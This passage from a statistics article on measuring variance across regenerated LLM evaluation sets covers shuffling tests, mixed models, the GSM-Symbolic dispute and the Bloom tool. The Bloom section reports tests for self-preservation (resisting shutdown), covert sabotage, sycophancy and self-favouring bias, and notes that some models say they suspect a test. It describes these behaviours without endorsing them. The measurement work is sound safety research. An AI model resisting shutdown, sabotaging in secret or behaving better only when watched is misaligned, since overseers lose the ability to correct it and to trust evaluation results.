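With a shuffling test, the evaluator doesn't have to choose a formula. The evaluator pools the results from all the sets, randomly divides them into five sets of the original size, and records the spread of the scores. After several thousand repetitions, the p-value is the share of shuffles with at least as much spread as the real sets. The shuffle has to match the way the sets were built. If each set had new templates, all the queries from one template must move together. If all the sets used the same templates, queries can be swapped only with others from the same template. If the sets had topic quotas, queries must be shuffled within each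 topic.

Researchers apply the same principle when they resample data to calculate intervals. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions rather than single paraphrases, because paraphrases of one question are not independent. It also includes a null test that compares two samples from the same model, so any difference it reports must be a false alarm. An evaluator can do the same with query sets by repeatedly splitting one large set into five random parts and testing each split. If the method reports a difference in much more than 5% of the splits, it underestimates how much results vary by chance.

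### Mixed models

The chi-squared test becomes awkward when sets differ in size, when the model answers each query several times, or when the evaluator wants to allow for the length or topic of the queries. A mixed model can handle all of this in one regression. For yes-or-no results, it usually works with the log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), and a simple version is

log-odds of a hit = overall level + effect of set j + effect of query i.

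The regression treats the effects of sets and queries as random effects, meaning draws from normal distributions around zero, and estimates the variance of each distribution. The variance of the set effects plays the same role as the excess variance above. If the answers are yes-or-no and each query has only one, the regression cannot separate the query effect from the randomness of the model's answers. A regression with both set and query effects therefore needs at least two answers per query or several AI models that answer the same queries.

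Długosz and colleagues used such a regression to compare the original GSM8K questions with 50 variants of each. It gave each template its own difficulty level and estimated whether a model did better or worse on variants in general. A second version added a measure of how many digits a question's numbers contain. Including such a measure lets an evaluator check whether a difference between sets remains after accounting for a known difference in their content.

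Leaving out a random effect can make the standard error too large or too small. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six small models on 1,497 shared questions from 14 subjects. With a random effect for subject only, the standard error of the difference between two models was 1.57 points. Adding one for question reduced it to 1.30, because the regression then accounted for all the models having answered the same questions. In a comparison of query sets with repeated answers, omitting the query effect treats those answers as independent, which makes the standard error too small, and chance variation is mistaken for real differences between sets.

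A mixed model cannot make up for having few sets. In the five-set example, maximum likelihood, a common default for yes-or-no data, would estimate the standard deviation between sets at about 3.0 points instead of 3.7, because it in effect divides by five where the earlier calculation divided by four. The usual test compares how well the regression fits with and without the set effect. Here it gives a p-value of about 0.10, even after the standard correction for the fact that a variance cannot be negative, but it relies on an approximation that is only good with many sets. If the evaluator instead simulates data with no set effect and checks how often the fit improves at least as much, the p-value returns to about 0.04.

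The software may also report a variance of exactly zero. In an early version of a simulation by Mandujano Reyes, a regression estimated both of its variances as zero even though the yes-or-no data were weakly clustered. With five sets, a zero is common even when real differences exist, as the 26% figure above shows. A zero estimate should come with an interval, which will often extend to several points.

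According to Keller and colleagues, evaluators can check some of a mixed model's assumptions. But five sets are too few to check whether set effects follow a normal distribution. In the example, four similar scores and one outlier might suggest that most runs of the generator are alike and an occasional run goes wrong. The regression would estimate moderate variation among all runs, which would be misleading about both the typical runs and the faulty ones.

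### Testing several AI models

An evaluator who runs ten AI models on the same five sets can do a chi-squared test for each model. If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, at least one of the ten would be significant 40% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each p-value would have to be below 0.005. Holm's version applies that threshold only to the smallest p-value. If it passes, the next smallest has to be below 0.05 / 9, then 0.05 / 8, and so on until one fails. Holm's version limits false alarms to the same rate as Bonferroni's and misses fewer real differences. The p-value of 0.04 from the five-set example would not be significant under either correction if the evaluator had tested just one other model and found no significant difference for it.

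Mandujano Reyes simulated the effect of the Bonferroni correction on comparisons between four equally good models. At least one of the six tests gave a false alarm in 19% of the simulations without the correction and in 4% with it. If the tests had been independent, the rate without the correction would have been 26%. It was lower because the comparisons shared models, so the false alarms tended to occur together.

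Chance can also make a query set stand out for several models at once. The same queries are often hard for different models, so a set that happens to contain many of them will give most models unusually low scores. If the fourth set stands out for eight models out of ten, those eight results are not separate confirmations of the difference, because they all come from the same 200 queries. Only new query sets can provide independent confirmation.

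The evaluator can avoid much of the problem with a single test, by averaging the results of all ten models on each query and comparing the sets on these averages. The test uses the actual variance of the averages between queries in place of p(1 − p). It tests whether some sets are harder for the models as a group, so it would miss a change of set that helps some models and hurts others by the same amount.

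The appropriate correction for multiple tests depends on the claim. Długosz and colleagues tested 20 models separately and found significant changes between the original questions and the variants for eight of them, where one would be expected by chance. They applied Holm's correction to judge the effect across all the models, but also reported the uncorrected p-values because they were mainly interested in how individual models fail. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, includes corrections for multiple tests and methods for clustered queries.

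### Rare behaviours

Many safety evaluations look for behaviour that a model shows only occasionally, and the familiar formulas are unreliable for such rare events. At a true rate of 2%, a set of 100 queries has a 13% chance of producing no cases, since 0.98 to the power of 100 is 0.13. Among five such sets, at least one will produce no cases about half the time. A set with no cases therefore doesn't show that its queries are unable to trigger the behaviour or, if it was the only set, that the model never shows it.

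The usual margin of error is misleading when there are no hits. The estimated variance p(1 − p) / n is then zero, so the 95% interval has no width, as if the true rate were certain to be zero. This normal approximation rests on the central limit theorem (CLT). Miller recommends it as the standard method, but *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) criticises its widespread use. In the paper's simulations, where true accuracies were spread evenly between 0 and 1, nominal 95% intervals based on 100 questions contained the true value 92.5% of the time. Intervals from resampling the questions also did poorly.

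An average shortfall of 2.5 points is tolerable for many purposes, and Bowyer and colleagues accept that the approximation works well with thousands of questions. But the errors are much larger when the true rate is near 0% or 100%. At a true rate of 2%, the interval misses at least 13% of the time with 100 queries, because every set without a hit gives an interval containing only zero. The approximation is adequate in the five-set example, where each set has about 46 hits.

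Better methods take no more effort. Clopper and Pearson's exact interval includes every rate reasonably compatible with the count. For no hits in 100 queries, it extends from 0 to 3.6%. Wilson's interval, an approximation that works well in small samples, extends to 3.7%. A Bayesian interval that starts by treating all rates as equally likely runs from 0.03% to 3.6%. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson and Bayesian intervals because the exact one tends to be wider than necessary. By all three methods, finding no hits in 100 queries is compatible with a true rate of 2%, or even 3%. An evaluator needs about 150 queries to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one hit if the true rate is 2%, and about 3,000 if it is 0.1%.

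If one set of 100 queries produces no hits and another produces five, the difference could still be due to chance. When two sets of equal size have the same true rate, five hits will all land in the same set about one time in 16. Fisher's exact test, which does this calculation precisely, gives a p-value of 0.06. For more than two sets, randomly shuffling the results among them many times gives an estimate of how often chance alone would produce differences as large as those observed. The chi-squared distribution is unreliable when the expected number of hits per set is below about five, so at a rate of 2%, each set would need at least 250 queries to use it.

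Bayesian methods can also estimate how much the true rates of the sets differ. Bowyer and colleagues use a beta-binomial model for questions that come in groups, and the same model can describe query sets. Each set has its own true rate, drawn from a beta distribution around an overall rate θ. The variance of these rates is

θ(1 − θ) / (d + 1),

so a large d means that the sets are alike. In their simulations with grouped questions, this was the only method they tried whose intervals contained the true value as often as intended at every sample size.

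The model needs a starting assumption about d, called a prior, which strongly affects the result when there are only five sets. The prior in the published simulations would be a poor choice for regenerated sets, because it gives d an average of 1 and makes values above 10 extremely unlikely. At an overall rate of 23%, d = 10 means the sets' true rates have a standard deviation of almost 13 points, so the prior practically rules out smaller differences. The excess of 3.7 points in the five-set example corresponds to d of about 130. An evaluator who expects runs of the same generator to be similar should choose a prior that allows differences of a few points or none, then repeat the analysis with another reasonable prior. If the conclusion changes, there are too few sets to support it.

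## Sets generated from templates and programs

Templates and programs are the easiest way to regenerate a query set. They produce thousands of queries in seconds and compute the answer to each, so nobody has to write answer keys by hand. But the queries differ only in the ways the author programmed.

### From a template to a query set

A template for a mathematics question might read "[Name] buys [n] notebooks at [p] euros each and pays with a [b]-euro note. How much change is due?" The template also needs a list of names, a range for each number, a formula for the answer (b − n × p) and a condition (n × p must not exceed b). A program draws a name and three numbers at random, and draws again if the numbers break the condition. With n = 4, p = 3 and b = 20, it produces a query whose answer is 8. Each filled-in copy is called an instance of the template.

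Filling in each template once produces a query set. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made 50 sets this way from their 100 GSM8K templates, so every set contains the same 100 problems with different names and numbers.

A mistake in a template affects every set, so comparing the sets cannot reveal it. Mirzadeh and colleagues used software to check that each template gives the original answer when filled with the original values. They also read ten random instances of each template and rechecked any question that fewer than two of their models had solved. Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, adapted these templates to 15 languages. As a further check, they ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 20 instances of each template and reviewed every template on which it made a mistake. They reworded one question, which asked how much more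 likely one dice result was than another, because both a ratio and a difference in percentage points were reasonable answers.

Conditions can change how often each number appears. In the notebook example, high prices and large quantities become rarer than their ranges suggest, because the program rejects totals above the value of the banknote. If a condition rules out most combinations, the original range may not contain enough valid ones for 50 different instances. Mirzadeh and colleagues therefore widened the ranges slightly in GSM-Symbolic, a change that later became a point of dispute.

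### Variance between templates and within them

Let q be the probability that a model solves a random instance of a given template. An easy template might have a q of 0.95 and a hard one 0.3. If the evaluator generates n instances of each template, the accuracy measured on a template has the variance

variance of q between templates + mean of q(1 − q) / n.

This is the earlier formula for generalized accuracy, with templates replacing queries and instances replacing repeated answers. The benchmark score is the average over k templates, so its variance as an estimate for all such templates is the whole sum divided by k.

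Enevoldsen and colleagues used 100 templates with 20 instances each, or 2,000 queries per language. The standard error of one model's score in one language was 2.29 percentage points, and differences between templates accounted for 93% of the variance. These two figures are enough to calculate the standard error for other numbers of instances.

| Instances of each of 100 templates | Queries in total | Standard error (points) |
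|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 500 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 2.3 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 2.2 |

After the first few instances of each template, only new templates improve precision much. Halving the standard error of 2.29 points would take about 400 templates. Enevoldsen and colleagues also estimate that about 213 of the original questions, each asked once, would give the same precision as the 2,000 generated queries.

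When an evaluator regenerates a set from the same templates, the scores vary only because of the values filled into the templates, since the choice of templates stays fixed. Suppose a model always solves questions from 80 of 100 templates and never solves those from the other 20. It will score exactly 80% on every regenerated set, but if the evaluator drew 100 new templates each time, its score would vary with a standard deviation of four percentage points.

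Real benchmarks are less extreme, but the difference can still be large. If Enevoldsen and colleagues regenerated all 2,000 queries in one language, the standard deviation of a model's score would be only about 0.6 points. An evaluator who used this figure as the standard error for grade-school mathematics in general would understate the true standard error by a factor of almost four.

An evaluator can estimate from a single benchmark how much the score would vary with a different set of templates. The evaluator calculates the model's accuracy on each template, takes the standard deviation of these accuracies and divides it by the square root of the number of templates. Enevoldsen and colleagues calculated their figure of 2.29 points this way. The method assumes that the templates are a random sample of the ones the evaluator cares about, which is doubtful if one person wrote them all.

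Ranking the models takes fewer templates than estimating their scores. With only 10 templates, the standard error of a score was 7.3 points, but the models' order had a rank correlation of 0.96 with their order on all 100. With 50 templates, the correlation was 0.99. All the models answer the same templates, so an unusually hard selection lowers every score but changes the order much less. The 0.96 correlation is somewhat inflated because the 10 templates are among the 100. The models also differ widely in size and accuracy, and 10 templates would be much less reliable for ranking two similar models.

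These results depend on what the generator varies, in this case names, numbers and surface details. Enevoldsen and colleagues point out that if a generator also changed the structure of the problems, its instances would vary more, so generating more of them would be more useful.

### The dispute over GSM-Symbolic

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, mostly small open ones, on their 50 sets. All except OpenAI's o1 models always generated the most probable next word, so repeating a query should give the same answer. The scores still varied from set to set. Google's Gemma2-9B scored more than 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst, and the gap for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini was about 15 points.

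For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was also above the middle of the range of scores on the new sets. Gemma2-9B solved 87% of the originals and an average of 79.1% of the variants, while GPT-4o solved 95% and 94.9%. When only the names changed, the scores varied less and the original score was close to the middle of the range. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy and made the scores vary more.

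Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some of the GSM8K questions had leaked into the models' training data. They also hypothesised that current LLMs are incapable of genuine logical reasoning and instead try to replicate the reasoning steps in their training data. They based this hypothesis partly on other experiments, which lengthened the problems or added an irrelevant remark. The irrelevant remarks reduced accuracy by up to 65%, but those questions follow a different specification, so the drop does not show how much a score depends on which queries are drawn.

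Gaps of 12 or 15 points between the highest and lowest scores are not unusual among this many sets. In 50 draws from a normal distribution, the highest and lowest values are 4.5 standard deviations apart on average. Gemma2-9B's scores had a standard deviation of 2.99 points, which implies a gap of about 13 points. If each set had contained 100 unrelated questions, the binomial formula would give a standard deviation of 4.1 points and a gap of about 18. For all 25 models, the published standard deviation is smaller than the binomial formula predicts, as expected when sets share their templates.

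The variation is still informative because Gemma2-9B did not choose its words at random, so its scores varied only because of the new names and numbers. A standard deviation of 2.99 points implies that the mean of q(1 − q) was about 0.09. Two random variants of the same question would therefore produce one right and one wrong answer about 18% of the time, a level of inconsistency that would be rare in a pupil who understood the question.

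The variation also increased when the problems had more steps, which Mirzadeh and colleagues took as a sign that the models were finding it harder to match patterns. Lower accuracy alone would explain much of the increase. When the problems had two more clauses, Gemma2-27B's average fell from 88.3% to 63.4%, and its standard deviation rose from 2.6 to 4.1 points. The binomial standard deviation for those averages rises from 3.2 to 4.8 points.

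#### Testing the drop in accuracy

In the ICLR blogpost *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov challenged Mirzadeh and colleagues' use of a one-sample t-test, which compares the average of the 50 scores with a fixed number, in this case the score on the original questions. But that score comes from only 100 questions and has its own chance error. Ivanova and colleagues argued for a two-sample z-test, which allows for error in both scores, and concluded that several of the reported effects were not statistically significant.

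The z-test also makes a questionable assumption, that the original questions and the variants are unrelated. They share templates, so part of the chance error cancels when their scores are compared. A third approach treats the original questions as a 51st set, with one more instance of each template. For Gemma2-9B's drop of 7.9 points, the approaches give quite different results on the published figures.

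| How the test treats the score of 87% on the originals | Standard error of the drop (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| As an exact number | 0.4 | Below 0.001 |
| As a score on 100 unrelated questions | 4.1 | 0.05 |
| As a score on one more instance of each template | 3.0 | 0.01 |

The third approach fits the design best. It provides moderate evidence that this model did worse on the variants, though the evidence is far weaker than the original test suggested. It also assumes that the original questions would be typical instances of their templates if the model had never seen them. This is true only if the new numbers are no harder.

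Mirzadeh and colleagues replied in an appendix to a revised version of their paper. They reject the assumption that a model is equally likely to answer each question correctly, as if every answer were a toss of the same coin. Their example is a pupil who can solve all primary-school questions and no secondary-school ones. On a test with ten of each, the pupil will always score 50%, although the coin model predicts a standard deviation of 11 points. An ideal reasoner would likewise solve either every renamed version of a question or none. Gemma2-9B did not behave like this even when only the names changed. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results would not be significant under their critics' assumptions, and that they should have stated their own more clearly. They leave readers to choose between the two views.

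The reply defends their claim about inconsistency well, but not their claim that accuracy fell. The pupil is like the model that always solves the same 80 templates, and any variation between renamed sets departs from that ideal. But if a model solves some versions of a question and fails others, its score on the original versions is partly luck, and more so the more inconsistent the model is. A test of the drop in accuracy has to allow for that luck.

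#### The 2026 re-evaluation

Długosz and colleagues reran 20 of the open models, used the regression described earlier and calculated p-values by resampling whole templates 2,000 times. Nineteen of the 20 models did worse on the variants, and scores across all 20 fell by an average of 5.3 points. Only one of the eight significant changes mentioned earlier remained significant after the correction for multiple tests. That change was in Phi-2, a small Microsoft model from 2023, whose accuracy fell from 60% to 39.7%.

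The other 12 models may still have become less accurate. With only 100 original questions, the study could easily miss a drop of several points. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, fell by 7.1 points with a p-value of 0.08. But the 19 drops are not independent evidence. If the original numbers happened to be easy, most models would have done worse on the variants even without any leak of training data.

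The variants contained larger numbers, with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic (the largest gap between two cumulative distributions) of 0.12. Mirzadeh and colleagues had said that the range of numbers did not increase significantly and that their models could handle the arithmetic. When they checked the calculations that Gemma2-9B wrote out, 98.9% were correct on the originals and 98.3% on the variants. But if a problem takes four calculations, the chance of getting them all right falls from 95.7% to 93.4%, which would account for 2.3 points of the drop.

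To control for the size of the numbers, Długosz and colleagues added up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question. A question containing 20 and 300 gets 1.3 + 2.5 = 3.8. Once the regression included this measure, the difference between originals and variants was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

This does not mean that larger numbers explain the whole drop in those four models. For Gemma-2B, the odds of a correct answer on a variant were 0.42 times the odds on an original before the adjustment and 0.49 times after it. The p-value rose from 0.03 to 0.08, past the significance threshold, but the estimated effect hardly changed. For Phi-3.5-mini, the odds ratio rose from 0.33 to 0.59, so number size probably explains more of its drop.

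Długosz and colleagues got stronger evidence about Phi-2 by asking the models to write a short Python program for each problem and letting a computer do the arithmetic. Phi-2 then solved 63% of the originals and 66.6% of the variants, so its 20-point drop disappeared. Apparently it could still work out how to solve the variants but had made mistakes in the calculations. For five of the eight models, the drop was not significant with any of the four alternative prompts, including two that kept the answers in ordinary language.

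The two studies' results also differ for individual models. On the original questions, their scores for the same model differ by up to 22 points. Długosz and colleagues suspect that the model files later changed or that the prompts differed slightly. The 2024 results may contain errors too. In five cases, a base model and its instruction-tuned version have the same published average and standard deviation on the variants, which is much more likely to be a copying mistake than a coincidence. One of these cases is Llama-3-8B, which scored 13.6 points higher on the variants in the first study and 7.6 points lower in the second. The average drop for the 20 models was still similar, at 5.9 and 5.3 points.

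Enevoldsen and colleagues made a third measurement using corrected templates and mostly newer open models. Across 705 combinations of model and language, accuracy was 3.1 points lower on the variants than on the originals. The drop was largest in Russian, at 5.5 points. In English, it was 1.7 points, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to 4.0, so the data are compatible with no drop.

Together, the studies support a modest average drop among small open models, caused partly by larger numbers. They do not show that the models cannot reason. Training on the original questions remains a plausible cause for some models, such as Gemma2-9B and Mathstral-7B, for which Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation. Comparing the 50 sets only with each other could not have revealed the shift to larger numbers, because all 50 contain it.

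### Programs that build whole cases

Some programs construct each case without templates. *AQA-Bench* (Yang, Zhao and Xie, 2024) tests whether language models can follow simple search procedures. In one task, the model guesses a hidden number and gets feedback after each guess on whether the number is higher or lower. In two others, it explores a network of points and sees only the connections from its current position. Each task also has a version with a story, such as a hero guessing the number of coins in a witch's chest or an explorer visiting caves.

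Yang and colleagues generated four independent sets of 400 cases for each task and ran two small models from 2023 on all of them. The sets differed only in their hidden numbers and networks. The program, the size of the networks, the range of hidden numbers, the instructions and the scoring stayed the same. They also turned off random word choice. On the main measure, no set's score differed from the average of the four by more than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

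This is about as close as one would expect, since the standard error for 400 independent cases is at most 0.024 when scores lie between 0 and 1 and average 0.6. The sets also had few cases in common, as two random sets of 400 drawn from about 32,800 possible hidden numbers would share around five.

Yang and colleagues concluded that 400 cases were enough to represent a model's performance at this level of difficulty, and used only the first set for the rest of the study. For these two models, that seems justified for claims about cases from the same program with the same instructions. But the results for the story versions show that agreement among the sets is weak evidence of how the models would score if the task were described differently. The scores below are averages over the four sets, and lower is better. For the number game, the score is the distance between the best guess and the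 hidden number as a share of the range. For the networks, it is the share of points the model never visited.

| Task | Llama2-7B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Guess the number, plain | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Guess the number, story | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Depth-first search, plain | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Depth-first search, story | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Breadth-first search, plain | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Breadth-first search, story | 0.76 | 0.72 |

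Changing the description moved the scores by 0.11 to 0.52, many times more than changing the cases. In breadth-first search, where the model should visit all nearby points before moving further away, Llama2-7B did better with the plain version and Vicuna-7B did better with the story. An evaluator with only one version could have regenerated the cases many times and found the same model ahead each time. The story versions of the network tasks also leave out the instruction to use a particular procedure, so the two versions differ in more than wording.

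Perfect agreement between sets may just mean that the task is too hard for the model. Vicuna-7B got the worst possible score on the story version of the number game in all four sets. A model that fails every case gets the same score on any set, so this agreement is not evidence that the cases are equally difficult.

Other programs start from existing texts. ArxivRollBench, for example, turns scientific articles into test queries. Researchers generated 32 sets from the same articles and tested one model on all of them. The standard deviation of its scores was below one point. With 32 sets, the true standard deviation is unlikely to be more than a third higher than this estimate.

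The articles, the program and the tested model were the same for every set. The articles have the same role as templates in GSM-Symbolic, so any differences in difficulty between them cancel when the sets are compared. The result therefore shows that the score depends little on which queries the program makes from these articles. The researchers would have to draw new articles for each set to measure how much the score depends on the choice of articles. They would also have to test more models to see whether the differences between models are equally stable.

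## Sets written by language models

Whether a model has flattered a user or resisted a shutdown cannot be calculated like the answer to a mathematics question. Tests of such behaviour need varied, believable situations, and a language model can write hundreds of them from a short description. However, these situations also reflect habits of the language model that nobody programmed, and the same language model often plays the user and marks the replies.

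### How Bloom builds a test

Bloom (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source tool that writes and runs tests of this kind. Anthropic released it in December 2025. The evaluator supplies a configuration file with a description of the behaviour, optional example transcripts, and settings such as conversation length. This file is called the seed, but it is a specification, not a random seed. Language models then carry out four stages, each of which can produce different results when the run is repeated.

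| Stage | What the language model does | What can differ in a repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Reads the description and examples, and writes a longer account of the behaviour | The interpretation, which the later stages inherit |
| Ideation | Writes scenarios, each with a situation, a simulated user and instructions for the model under test | The scenarios |
| Rollout | Plays the user and any software tools in a conversation with the model under test, called the target | The opening message, the later turns, the tool results and the target's replies |
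| Judgment | Scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the behaviour | The score, even for an identical transcript |

A rollout is one conversation, and a suite is a collection of rollouts, equivalent to a query set. Running Bloom again regenerates everything in the last column at once, so a difference between two suites could come from any stage.

An evaluator can separate the effects of the stages by saving the output of one stage and repeating only the later ones. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, a newer version of the tool, makes this easy because it writes the scenarios in a separate step and lets the evaluator choose different models as author, simulated user and judge. Suppose a suite's score has a standard deviation of 2 points when the evaluator repeats only the judgment, 4 when she also repeats the conversations, and 6 when she also generates new scenarios. The variances are 4, 16 and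 36, so judgment contributes 4, the conversations 12 and the scenarios 20.

Gupta and colleagues measured some of these sources. They had several judges score each of 50 transcripts five times. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score, while the scores from OpenAI's GPT-5 varied considerably. They also ran each of 50 scenarios five times. Some scenarios nearly always triggered the behaviour and others almost never did, but those with middling average scores varied widely between runs. The scale explains part of this pattern, since five scores that average close to 1 or 10 must be close together. Even so, a suite with many middling scenarios would vary more between reruns than one made up of clear cases.

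### Three suites for each model and behaviour

For their published benchmark, Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models on four behaviours:

- delusional sycophancy, or going along with a user's delusions
- instructed long-horizon sabotage, or secretly completing a harmful side task that the test assigns
- self-preservation, or resisting shutdown or replacement
- self-preferential bias, or favouring itself when it should judge neutrally.

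Gupta and colleagues generated three suites of 100 rollouts for every pair of model and behaviour, using Claude Opus 4.1 at all four stages. The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of rollouts that score at least 7 out of 10. Error bars show the standard deviation of this rate across the three suites, and the researchers describe its variance as "generally low".

How low it should be depends on the rate. The table applies the binomial formula to four of the average rates in the chart Anthropic published with its announcement.

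| Target and behaviour | Elicitation rate | Standard deviation expected by chance (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking, delusional sycophancy | 2% | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, self-preservation | 10% | 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, self-preferential bias | 43% | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, self-preservation | 85% | 3.6 |

Error bars of three to five points are therefore unsurprising for most pairs and are not evidence of excess variance, but three suites are too few to rule it out. If chance alone produces a standard deviation of 5 points and real differences between suites double the variance, three suites will still show a standard deviation of 5 points or less 39% of the time.

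The benchmark's 64 pairs of model and behaviour together provide much more information than any single error bar. An evaluator could divide each pair's squared standard deviation by the variance expected by chance, then average the 64 ratios. Without excess variance, the average would be close to 1, with a standard error of about 0.13. An average above 1.3 would be good evidence that suites differ by more than chance. The evaluator would have to exclude pairs with rates near zero, which would make the test slightly less precise.

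Gupta and colleagues also repeated suites for three behaviours five times each and found consistently more variance for self-preservation. They attribute this to GPT-5's inconsistency as a judge and to longer conversations. Each behaviour had a different evaluator model and a different target, so this experiment alone cannot separate these causes from the behaviour itself.

Claude Opus 4.1 wrote the scenarios, acted in them and judged the results in every suite of the benchmark, so the rates could be wrong even if their variance was low. Gupta and colleagues therefore also tested Bloom on models with known quirks. They gave a model secret instructions to show a trait, such as flattery, and compared it with the same model without the instructions. Bloom clearly separated the two versions for nine of ten traits. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model turned out to show about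 as often as the instructed one.

In a second check, Bloom ranked four Claude models on self-preferential bias in the same order as an earlier test by Anthropic. The two results are not fully independent, because the configuration file included example transcripts that imitated the earlier test.

Some errors would affect all suites equally. Gupta and colleagues found that several newer Claude models and Grok 4 repeatedly remarked that they were probably being tested. If a target behaves better when it suspects a test, its measured rates of bad behavior could be too low in every suite, even if the suites agree closely.

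### The effective number of queries

Bloom has a diversity setting that can produce groups of related queries. When it is 0.2, a suite of 50 queries contains ten scenarios, each in its original form and in four altered versions.

Dividing the number of queries by the design effect gives the effective number, the number of independent queries that would give an equally precise score:

n / (1 + ρ(m − 1)),

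for n queries with m versions of each scenario. If ρ, the correlation between versions, is 0.5, the 50 queries are worth 50 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 17. At an elicitation rate of 40%, the standard deviation of the suite's score is then 12 points, compared with 6.9 for 50 independent queries.

| Scenarios | Versions of each | Queries | Effective number if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 17 |
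| 10 | 10 | 100 | 18 |
| 10 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 20 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 33 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 50 |

As with instances of a template, extra versions soon add almost nothing, while doubling the number of scenarios doubles the effective number.

The value of 0.5 is only an illustration, but an evaluator can estimate ρ by counting how often two versions of the same scenario give different results. If the overall rate is p, the expected share of such pairs is 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ). For example, when p is 40%, two unrelated queries give different results 48% of the time. If two versions of the same scenario give different results only 24% of the time, ρ is 0.5.

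A low-diversity setting can still be useful. If five versions of one scenario give very different scores, the behaviour depends on details that the evaluator may have thought unimportant. But a suite meant to estimate an overall rate should have as many different scenarios as possible.

### How much language models repeat themselves

In a low-diversity suite, labels show which versions belong together. A language model can also write several queries based on the same idea without labeling them as related, which leads the evaluator to overestimate the effective number of queries.

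Researchers usually measure repetition with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is close to 1 for texts that say nearly the same thing and close to 0 for unrelated ones. *Artificial Hivemind* collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended questions. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's answers to the same question was above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

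Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these figures exaggerate the repetition. Two answers to the same question share its topic, format and vocabulary, so they are similar even when their ideas differ. In the original data, answers that expressed different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. The published share of pairs above 0.8 was two to three times as high, so some repetition remains after allowing for this. Neither study compares the models with people, so it is unclear whether people would repeat themselves less.

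Language models' answers can concentrate heavily on one idea. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 recent models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers used a river. For 43 older models, the share was 90.2%. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so this is close to a worst case.

A similar concentration in a query set would greatly reduce its effective size. Suppose a generator writes 100 queries, of which 80 are variations on one scenario and the other 20 are all different. When groups differ in size, m in the formula becomes the average size of the group that a randomly chosen query belongs to, which is about 64 here. With ρ = 0.5, the 100 queries provide only about as much information as three independent ones.

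Regenerating the set may not reveal this loss. If every run favours the same scenario, as with the river, the scores will be close together even though they depend mostly on how the target handles that one situation. The evaluator would see the scores vary widely if each run favoured a different scenario.

The easiest way to get more varied queries is to ask the model for originality, but this may change the wording more than the ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five such instructions, for example telling the model that it was a poet known for startling images. All five increased the variety of the embeddings. With the strongest instruction, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not a significant change.

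Unusual requests seem to produce more varied text. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) describes about 1.1 million poems by 16 open models. Poems on common topics were often repetitive, but those written for especially rare or unusual requests approached the variety of human poets' work. A generator could also start each query from a different piece of outside information. A language model wrote the questions in *PLURAL* (2026), a dataset about human values, from the profiles of individual survey participants. Of about 150,000 pairs of questions for people with similar profiles, only 3.3% had a similarity above 0.75.

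Another approach is to give the generator a memory. The system in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* stores every accepted idea, rejects new ones that are too similar, and shows the model which topics it has already covered. It also discards ideas that the model rates as obvious. Near-duplicates fell from an average of 5.6% to zero. This was almost guaranteed, because the filter and the measurement used the same similarity threshold of 0.85 to define a duplicate. However, a check with a second embedding model supported the result.

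For regenerated sets, the evaluator should empty the memory before each new set, or the later sets will be made from ideas the earlier ones didn't use. Discarding obvious ideas is also risky when the queries are meant to represent real use, since much of what people ask is obvious. A similarity threshold is a poor way to count ideas. In the data from Schaeffer and colleagues, two queries with a similarity above 0.8 could be about a river and a thief. The evaluator should read a sample of the queries, or have a language model name the core idea of each and check some of its labels.

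### What changes with the generator

Gupta and colleagues compared four ideation models by asking each for 100 questions that test political bias. Another model then classified the questions. All four covered a fairly even range of topics but differed in other ways.

| Ideation model | Favoured type of question | Political slant of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Requests for an opinion | No marked slant reported |
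| Grok 4 | Requests for an opinion | More questions with a strong Democratic slant than the others |
| GPT-5 | Policy | Almost all neutral |
| Kimi K2 | Policy | Significantly more questions with a strong conservative slant |

Giving the model two example questions, one from each side of the political spectrum, made the wording of its questions more charged in both directions. Giving it web access and suggesting that it look at the two main parties' platforms led to mostly neutral questions about policy. The report is inconsistent about the effect of reasoning effort. According to the main text, it made no meaningful difference, but according to the appendix, turning extended reasoning off produced an almost perfect balance across the political spectrum.

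The experiment compared the questions and did not test how targets answered them. A larger share of charged questions could still shift a score, as the extra insistent users did in the earlier example.

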